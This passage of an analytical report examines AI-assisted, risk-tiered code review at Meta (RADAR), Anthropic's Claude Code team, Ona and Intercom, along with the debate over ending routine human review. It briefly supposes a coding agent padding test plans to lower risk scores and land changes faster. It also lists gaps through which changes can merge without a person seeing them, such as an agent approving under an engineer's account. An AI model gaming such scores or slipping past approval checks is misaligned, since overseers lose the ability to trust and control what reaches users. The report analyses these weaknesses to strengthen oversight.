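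Codemods that follow fixed rules skip both the risk score and the AI reviewer, because engineers have approved the codemod itself. They are the closest thing at Meta to the standard change in IT operations.

A person's change has to be among the safest 5%, while an approved runbook's only has to be in the safest half. This difference makes sense because a runbook does the same job over and over, and an engineer's next change may be nothing like the last. People can also still choose to wait for a human reviewer.

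Organisations within Meta can set their own thresholds, and one has relaxed its threshold for automated changes so much that it effectively relies on the AI reviewer alone. Abreu and colleagues decided against having a language model write out a number as the risk score, because its scores might not be comparable from one change to the next. If the AI reviewer's 8 out of 10 is such a number, it is a weak safeguard without the risk score.

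The exclusions also have gaps. RADAR bars runbooks with "test" in their names so that automation doesn't change test infrastructure unsupervised, but a runbook called "coverage" would get past this rule. RADAR covers configuration only partly, by blocking certain configuration files in people's changes. Meta acknowledged in 2025 that configuration causes many of its incidents and that its models for predicting those incidents were at an earlier stage.

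### How a runbook earns autonomy

A runbook can land changes automatically only if, over the past 60 days, it caused no incidents, had few reverts and few rejections by human reviewers, and landed enough changes to judge its record. Meta can then put it on the approved list and raise its daily cap.

Meta can treat two runbooks differently even if they make identical edits. Suppose a runbook deletes unused functions, and one of its changes scores at the 35th percentile. Under the default threshold of P20, a person has to review the change. Once the runbook is on the approved list, the same change can land without human review. If one of the runbook's changes then causes an incident, the runbook loses its clean record until the incident is more than 60 days old, and Meta may block it permanently.

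This guards against the drift that affects lists of pre-approved IT changes, but a zero-incident rule is easier to meet for runbooks that land few changes. A runbook that causes one incident per 10,000 changes and lands 200 changes in 60 days has a 98% chance of a clean record. One that is ten times safer but lands 2,000 changes a day has only a 30% chance, because it makes 120,000 changes in the same period. For small runbooks, the low daily cap probably helps more than the zero-incident rule, because it limits the harm done before anyone notices a problem.

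The rejection rate also becomes less informative once a runbook is allowed to land changes automatically, because people then review few of its changes. Sending a random sample to reviewers each week would keep the rate useful. Meta could also follow Ona and treat a new model behind RACER as a material change.

### RADAR's results

RADAR had reviewed 535,290 changes and landed 331,720 of them (62%). At its peak, it reviewed 25,000 changes a day. Reverts were one third as common among the landed changes as among other changes, and incidents were one fiftieth as common.

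Both rates are per change reviewed, but only landed changes can cause incidents. If all the incidents and reverts came from the 331,720 changes that RADAR landed, and the comparison group contains only landed changes, then RADAR's incident rate per landed change was 1/31 of the comparison group's, and its revert rate was just over half of the group's.

A more serious problem is that RADAR selects changes that were already unlikely to cause incidents. In Abreu and colleagues' test, the lower-scoring half of changes caused 11.5% of the incidents, so its incident rate was about one eighth of the higher-scoring half's, even without RADAR. RADAR then excludes sensitive code, and its AI reviewer tends to approve changes to things like formatting and comments. If such changes are one sixth as risky as others with the same score, their incident rate would be one forty-eighth of the higher-scoring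 half's. That is close to the published result, and it would hold even if the AI reviewer found no bugs.

The same bias can make review look harmful. Mockus and colleagues found that changes with more reviewers, and changes to better-tested code, were more likely to cause incidents. They attribute this to engineers already sensing which changes are dangerous and checking them more. They chose other predictors for the production model because they couldn't deploy one that seemed to discourage review.

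RADAR's low incident rate is still informative despite selection bias, because a low tier is supposed to contain changes that rarely cause harm, and this one apparently does. Suppose other changes cause incidents at the 0.17% rate in Abreu and colleagues' test data. One fiftieth of that rate is about 1 in 29,000. A $25 human review that catches half the harm would then be worth its cost only if the average incident cost more than about $1.5 million, or $900,000 using the rate per landed change.

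The results can't show whether human review would have made these changes safer, because Meta didn't assign changes to RADAR at random. A randomized trial would be a lot of work even for Meta, because if human review halved an incident rate of 1 in 29,000, detecting the difference would take roughly 1.4 million changes in each group. A trial that counted reverts instead could be much smaller, since reverts are more common.

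Meta could also compare changes on either side of a threshold. At P50, a change at the 49th percentile can land automatically while one at the 51st goes to a human reviewer, yet the two are about equally risky. If reverts dropped sharply just above the threshold, human review would probably be the reason.

### The looser threshold and the "330% reduction"

Meta also relaxed a threshold from P25 to P50, presumably the one for approved automation. RADAR's approval rate then reached 60.31%, but the paper doesn't give the earlier rate. It concludes that safety held steady, but it reports reverts and incidents only for all 535,290 changes together, so its figures don't show whether either became more common after the threshold was relaxed.

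A pooled incident rate could hide a large increase. Suppose the first 400,000 changes caused 4 incidents and the remaining 135,290 caused 7. The rate would have risen fivefold, but the overall rate would still be only 1 in 49,000. Some rise is likely, because the move admits changes with higher scores than any that passed before. Meta could show whether the rate rose sharply by publishing the rates for changes between P25 and P50.

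The paper also reports that RADAR reduced the median time to close a change by "over 330%", compared with human-reviewed changes. This can't be literally true, because a 100% reduction would bring the time to zero. DX's *What are code reviews even for* takes it to mean 3.3 times faster, a cut of about 70%. If Meta meant that human-reviewed changes took 330% longer, the cut would be 77%. Time spent waiting for and undergoing review fell by 35%. Selection probably contributes to these figures too, because simple changes tend to close quickly whoever reviews them.

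### The experts' check and Meta's own caveats

The best evidence about human review is in a footnote. Experts examined all the incidents and apparently judged that a human reviewer would not have detected any of them, though the footnote's wording is awkward. This evidence is useful because it concerns the changes RADAR handled instead of comparing them with riskier ones. Hindsight also tends to make faults look easier to spot, which makes a finding of none more impressive.

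But the experts presumably worked for Meta, and the paper doesn't give the number of incidents. The assumptions above imply about 18. If reviewers could catch 15% of such incidents, there would still be a 5% chance that they would have caught none of the 18.

The paper acknowledges that unmeasured differences between changes could affect the comparisons, that the mix of changes shifted as RADAR expanded, and that other policies may have changed at the same time as the threshold. Engineers can fix a fault without declaring an incident, and they sometimes revert a change only as a precaution. When several changes land close together, it can be hard to tell which one caused an incident. The paper doesn't fully specify the statistical analysis it used to estimate the time savings.

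It also warns that the results may not carry over to companies with weaker tests or less gradual releases. Meta's staged rollouts can stop a bad change before it becomes an incident, so a company that copied RADAR without them could have a much higher incident rate from the same changes.

Reviews also spread knowledge of the code among engineers. The paper mentions a network analysis in which the loss of this benefit is acceptable so far, but gives no figures from it.

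### Random trials on the riskiest changes

Meta has also run randomized trials on high-risk changes. *Code Reviewer Recommendation for High Risk Diffs at Scale* (Paraspatki, Reznicek and colleagues, July 2026) studied 15,794 changes from the riskiest 5%. For a random half, Meta assigned an extra reviewer and showed a warning if the author tried to land the change without an expert's approval. Authors could dismiss the warning by giving a reason.

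These changes got 6% more comments, and authors abandoned 13% more of them. The number whose final version scored below the high-risk line rose by 9.6%, while the time from publication to landing rose by only 0.45%. Meta chose the changes at random, so the extra reviewer and the warning almost certainly caused these differences.

However, the trial didn't measure incidents, and a change can score lower without being safer. In one of Mockus and colleagues' models, a longer test plan lowered the predicted risk, and the language model also takes the test plan as input. If low scores get an agent's changes landed faster, the agent could learn to pad its test plans. Meta would need to check periodically that changes whose scores fell during review cause fewer incidents.

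### What other projects can copy

PyTorch's new AI approver, GreenLight, is an open-source version of RADAR, according to InfoQ. When PyTorch announced the plan in May, it said that RADAR's approvals inside Meta were good and that it aimed to speed up changes that are already easy to review, without lowering its standards.

Most of RADAR is easy to copy. Any team can exclude sensitive code, cap the number of automatic merges per day and give its automation more autonomy only after it has proved reliable. The risk score is much harder to copy because it needs a long and accurate record of which changes caused incidents. Abreu and colleagues had 1,981 examples to learn from, and a team with ten incidents a year would need nearly 200 years to collect as many.

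## Anthropic's Claude Code team: no reviewer, one or two

A team can use a model to set how many people must approve a change even without Meta's long record of incidents. Anthropic's team for Claude Code, its coding agent, does this and has a pressing reason to, because Claude writes about 90% of the product's code. *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang, 2026) describes a process in which automated checks do most of the reviewing and a classifier determines whether a change needs zero, one or two human reviewers.

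### From an engineer's laptop to users

A typical change goes through these stages:

1. **Before the pull request:** Claude runs the tests, the build and a style check. A second agent, which hasn't seen the first one's work, reviews the diff.
2. **CI:** any failed check blocks the merge.
3. **AI code review:** several agents look for bugs in parallel, others vote on each finding, and the findings that survive go on the pull request.
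4. **Security review:** a separate pass looks for security problems. An open finding from either review blocks the merge.
5. **Approval:** the classifier sets the number of people, and some paths always need a person.
6. **Merge queue:** the queue applies the change to the latest main code and runs the checks again.
7. **Release:** the change starts behind a feature flag, and Anthropic's employees use it first. It then reaches users on the "latest" channel and, later, those on the "stable" one.
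8. **Recovery:** the author and the on-call engineer watch for trouble, and switch off the flag, fix the fault or revert the change.

The merge queue catches faults that appear only when pull requests are combined. Suppose one pull request renames a function while another adds a call to it under the old name. Each passes CI separately, but together they break the build, so the second one to reach the queue fails.

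A documentation change needs no human sign-off and a high-risk change needs two, according to *When code review starts looking like test infrastructure* (claudenews, 2026). *Claude Reviewing Claude* (paddo, 2026) lists billing, the auto-updater and CI files among the paths that always need a human reviewer. The auto-updater is a good choice because it installs new versions on users' computers, and most of the process depends on undoing mistakes quickly. If a fault stops the updater from working, the team may have no quick way to deliver the fix.

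An agent's approval never counts as a person's. This is the right rule, but it works only if the system can distinguish agents' approvals from people's. GitHub couldn't do this at Bashi when an agent used an engineer's account.

### What the AI reviewers find

Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*, the March announcement of the review tool, describes a one-line change that looked routine but would have broken a service's authentication. The tool flagged it as critical. In Anthropic's internal use, the tool found issues in 84% of pull requests with more than 1,000 changed lines, averaging 7.5 issues. For those under 50 lines, the figures were 31% and 0.5. The large pull requests had 15 times as many issues but at least 20 times as many lines. The small ones therefore had more issues per line, which is another reason not to treat a small diff as safe.

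The voting stage can throw out false alarms, but it can't recover a bug that none of the bug-hunting agents raised. All of these agents are Claude, as paddo points out, so they may share blind spots. In paddo's logs, models from other companies did 51 reviews of changes that Claude had already reviewed, and 29 of these reviews found a serious bug. One of these bugs let a user read other users' files.

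The numbers are rough, because the serious bugs were in only about ten changes and a single pull request accounts for 12 of the 29 reviews. Some code also changed between Claude's review and the other model's, and Claude itself judged which findings were real. Even so, adding a second model looks worthwhile for changes that no person will read. Its findings would need checking too, since about a quarter of the other models' findings were wrong.

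The team changed its reviewer after one pull request went through more than 50 rounds of review overnight. The reviewer now stops after three rounds and asks the author to rethink the change. The cap saves money and also helps safety, because each extra round gives a bad change another chance to be approved by mistake. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) mentions another problem, a reviewer that spent most of its effort on code that predated the change.

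The team turns every past incident into a test case for the reviewer, and keeps a change to the reviewer's instructions, tools or model only if it raises the reviewer's score. Few of the other policies include anything this strict. However, the score can only cover harm that somebody noticed. A test set also needs harmless code changes, because otherwise a reviewer that objected to everything would get a perfect score.

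### Cutting human time until something breaks

Wang calls "did a human read the code?" an imprecise proxy for what could go wrong and which check would catch it. The team wants most pull requests to merge with at most one person involved, who can be the author, without increasing reverts or incidents. It tracks how many people approve each pull request, how many comments they write and how long the pull request waits for them.

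The team wants to save human time because of the volume of changes. In Anthropic's main repository, which is separate from Claude Code's, changes rose from about 2,500 a day in May to more than 30,000 in September. Reviewing 30,000 changes a day at 15 minutes each would take 7,500 hours, or the full working day of more than 900 people.

This goal differs from the rule p × d × L > c, under which a review has to be worth more than it costs. The Claude Code team instead removes human review as long as the rates of reverts and incidents don't rise. This is easier to apply because nobody has to estimate the loss from a fault that hasn't happened. It also stops the team from counting saved review time as a gain if engineers then spend that time on repairs.

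This approach is weak against rare harm, which takes a long time to show up in a rate. Suppose less review raises serious incidents from 1 to 1.5 a month. Over three months the team should expect 4.5 incidents instead of 3, but it still has a 34% chance of seeing 3 or fewer. By the time the increase is clear, the team may have cut review several more times. A breach that happens once in five years would hardly change the rate, so it makes sense that billing and the auto-updater have a fixed minimum of review that doesn't depend on the trend.

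### Twice the merges and fewer reverts

From June to September, the number of merged pull requests more than doubled, while the share the team reverted fell by more than 40%. If review had become much worse at catching the faults that lead to reverts, that share should have risen, so the figures are good evidence against a collapse in quality.

They are much weaker evidence that the process made changes safer. In the invented example below, agents add 1,000 routine changes, and the team gets no better at anything.

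| | Routine changes (0.4% reverted) | Risky changes (3.6% reverted) | Total reverts | Share reverted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June | 500 | 500 | 20 | 2.0% |
| September | 1,500 | 500 | 24 | 1.2% |

The share of merged pull requests that are reverted falls by 40%, though each kind of change is as risky as before. Splitting large changes into smaller pull requests could have a similar effect. The number of reverts still rises by a fifth, as it does whenever merges exactly double and the share falls by exactly 40% (2 × 0.6 = 1.2). Users notice the number of faults, not the rate per pull request.

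Feature flags may also have kept some failures out of the count, as claudenews suggests, because switching off a flag isn't a revert. September's changes had less time to be reverted before the team published its figures in mid-October. The models that write the code may have improved over the summer, which would reduce reverts under any review policy.

A before-and-after comparison can't separate these causes or show which layers helped. Revert and incident rates for each tier would be more informative, particularly those for changes that no person approved.

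### What Claude Ship lets customers set

Anthropic now sells parts of this process. *Introducing Claude Ship* (2026) announced a beta on 23 November with three agents. Code Review looks for bugs, PR Steward works on failed checks, merge conflicts and review comments, and Claude Approvals applies the customer's approval policy. The announcement repeats the June-to-September figures, but describes Claude's review as one layer of a broader process. A customer who uses the reviewer without flags, gradual release and quick rollback shouldn't expect the same results.

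According to Anthropic's *Claude Approvals* documentation, customers can set their own review tiers with a policy file in the repository. The file sets how many people must approve a change and whether Claude may approve it. A rule can depend on file paths, facts such as the number of changed lines, or a model's answer to a question such as how risky the change is. If several rules match, the strictest applies.

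Approvals reads the policy from the default branch, so a pull request can't loosen the rules that apply to it. The command for trying Claude Ship on a single pull request doesn't commit changes to CI workflows or to the files that instruct Claude, so engineers have to commit those themselves (Osmani, 2026, *A practical guide to shipping with Claude Code*).

The documentation is frank about how a change can still merge without a second person looking at it:

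- The customer hasn't made the approval check a required check in GitHub, so it blocks nothing.
- The policy asks for one person and the author counts as that person. If it asks for nobody, a bot's pull request can merge with no human involved.
- GitHub requires one approval and accepts Claude's.
- A rule lets Claude approve but doesn't require Code Review to pass. Such a rule starts no review itself, so Claude can approve a change that nothing has reviewed.

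Whether the author counts matters when comparing policies, because "two people" at one company can mean the same as "one reviewer" at another. Anthropic's product page, *Claude Ship*, says that customers can choose whether the author counts. It also recommends starting in observe mode, in which the tool posts its decisions but approves nothing, much like Vercel's silent phase.

Some of Anthropic's advice to customers is stricter than its own team's practice. Anthropic's course page *AI in the PR review loop* lists branch protection that requires a code owner's approval among its prerequisites. A tier with no human approver doesn't meet that requirement.

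### Ona and Intercom

At Ona, an AI can approve a low-risk change, but a person always merges it. Stark says the policy rests on the principles that engineers can't classify their own changes and that the AI reviews every change, whatever its tier. Besides the limits on size, migrations, infrastructure and login logic, a low-risk change can't touch audit logging, monitoring or the definitions of messages that services exchange. The head of product design and engineering must approve any change to the criteria or to the AI's instructions.

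Ona compared the four weeks before and after its first automatic approval on 13 March 2026, counting only pull requests written by people.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Median time to first approval | 2 hours 49 minutes | 3.8 minutes |
| Median lead time | 4.1 hours | 1.1 hours |
| Merged pull requests | 1,316 | 4,149 |
| Contributors | 39 | 43 |

The fall in waiting time is so large and sudden that the policy almost certainly caused most of it. The threefold rise in merges is harder to interpret because Ona also changed how it assigns reviewers. Stark reports that engineers began writing smaller pull requests because large ones tend to go to a person, so some of the extra merges may be the same work split into more pieces. Ona's deployment count also tripled, but it equals the number of merges divided by four weeks, so it isn't separate evidence. The effect on safety is unknown because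 the post gives no revert or incident rates.

The human merge shows auditors who merged a change and when. It probably does little to catch faults, since approval now arrives within minutes and engineers merge immediately. Stark argues that governance matters more than the model, and that the system would still work with a different one. Ona's own rule, which treats a new model as a material change to the policy, is wiser because the model decides both which changes count as low-risk and whether the code is good enough.

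Ona's low tier seems much larger than Intercom's, where AI approves 19.2% of pull requests without a human. At Ona, 73% of pull requests now get an approval within ten minutes, up from 13%, and the AI presumably accounts for most of the increase. A higher share isn't a better result, because a company whose code mostly handles customers' data should have a smaller low tier than one that mostly changes web pages.

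### What people learn from each other's changes

According to Wang, code review serves both to find faults and to build a shared understanding of the code across the team. Osmani writes in *Agentic Code Review* that this understanding used to develop without planning, as engineers learned how the system fitted together by reading one another's diffs.

Tiered review changes which code engineers read. Suppose ten engineers merge 200 pull requests a week and a colleague reads each one, so each engineer reads 20. If agents then double the output and 60% of changes skip human review, each engineer still reads 16 a week, but colleagues see only 40% of the changes, always in the same risky areas. If a coding agent wrote the unreviewed changes and the engineers who submitted them only skimmed them, nobody knows that code well.

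This can eventually weaken the high tier too. A reviewer of a payment change needs to know what the surrounding code does, and much of that code may have changed through the low tier. The loss would not appear in the revert or incident rate until an outage took longer to fix because nobody understood the code that failed.

According to InfoQ, the Claude Code team says nobody keeps a complete mental model of the codebase. That was surely true of most large programs before AI. A team can manage without anyone who understands everything, but it's in trouble if there's an important part that nobody understands. Asking an agent helps with understanding what the code does now, but it's less helpful for learning why the team chose that design, unless somebody wrote down the reason.

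### Whether routine human review should end

*The End of Code Review* (Monperrus, 2026), a position paper from June with no new data, argues that agents should replace mandatory human review for most changes. Its central claim is that having agents write code and people check it is a dead end. Agents produce plausible code whose errors are hard to see in a diff, and reviewers approve it because it looks right and the tests pass. The review provides little assurance, and the queue gets longer as agents get faster.

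Monperrus would instead have an independent agent review each change, and people would step in when an agent is uncertain or the change crosses a risk threshold. People would still review high-risk changes, new architecture and regulated code. Despite the paper's title, this is risk-tiered review with a very large low-risk tier.

*Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* takes nearly the opposite view. It proposes using agents at every stage of review but having people make the decisions, to preserve judgement, accountability and the team's understanding. Authors would check what the agents had written before opening a pull request, and reviewers would see the agents' evidence and make the final decision.

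Both papers rely on the same research at Microsoft, which found that only about 15% of review comments pointed to possible defects. Monperrus concludes from this that human review does little to find bugs, while *Rethinking* argues that reviewers need better tools. The figure can't settle the matter because it doesn't measure what share of bugs reviewers catch. Even if most of a reviewer's comments are about naming, the review has done its job if one of the others prevents a breach.

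Monperrus also cites the Microsoft researchers' conclusion that the main value of review lies in sharing knowledge and keeping code maintainable. This conclusion is in tension with the proposal. If people were never very good at finding bugs, replacing them reduces safety only a little, but it removes the benefits they were best at providing. Monperrus expects agents' explanations to spread knowledge more reliably than a busy colleague's comments, but concedes that teams would lose informal conversations and need pair programming or mentoring to make up for it.

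Monperrus probably has the better case on finding faults in routine changes. Agents can read the whole file, its history and its tests, and they don't get tired. The paper's evidence is indirect, because it relies on a benchmark of fixing known issues, and fixing a reported bug is a different task from noticing an unreported one. Monperrus also calls agents' reviews deterministic, although Ayyagari found that models can change their verdict on identical input. But paddo's results suggest that the natural way to catch the faults one model misses is to add a different model, not necessarily a person, and Monperrus also recommends using a different model.

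The sorting is the weaker part of the argument. If people see only what an agent flags, they won't see a risky change that the agent confidently judges to be routine. Two agents that agree a change is routine may both have missed the same permission check. *Rethinking* is stronger here because it treats putting a risky change in the low tier as a serious failure in itself and recommends that teams monitor the routing continuously.

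That monitoring should include a random sample of low-tier changes, because people who check only what the agents flag would miss mistakes the agents don't suspect. Reading the sample would also show engineers code that they wouldn't otherwise see under the tiered process.
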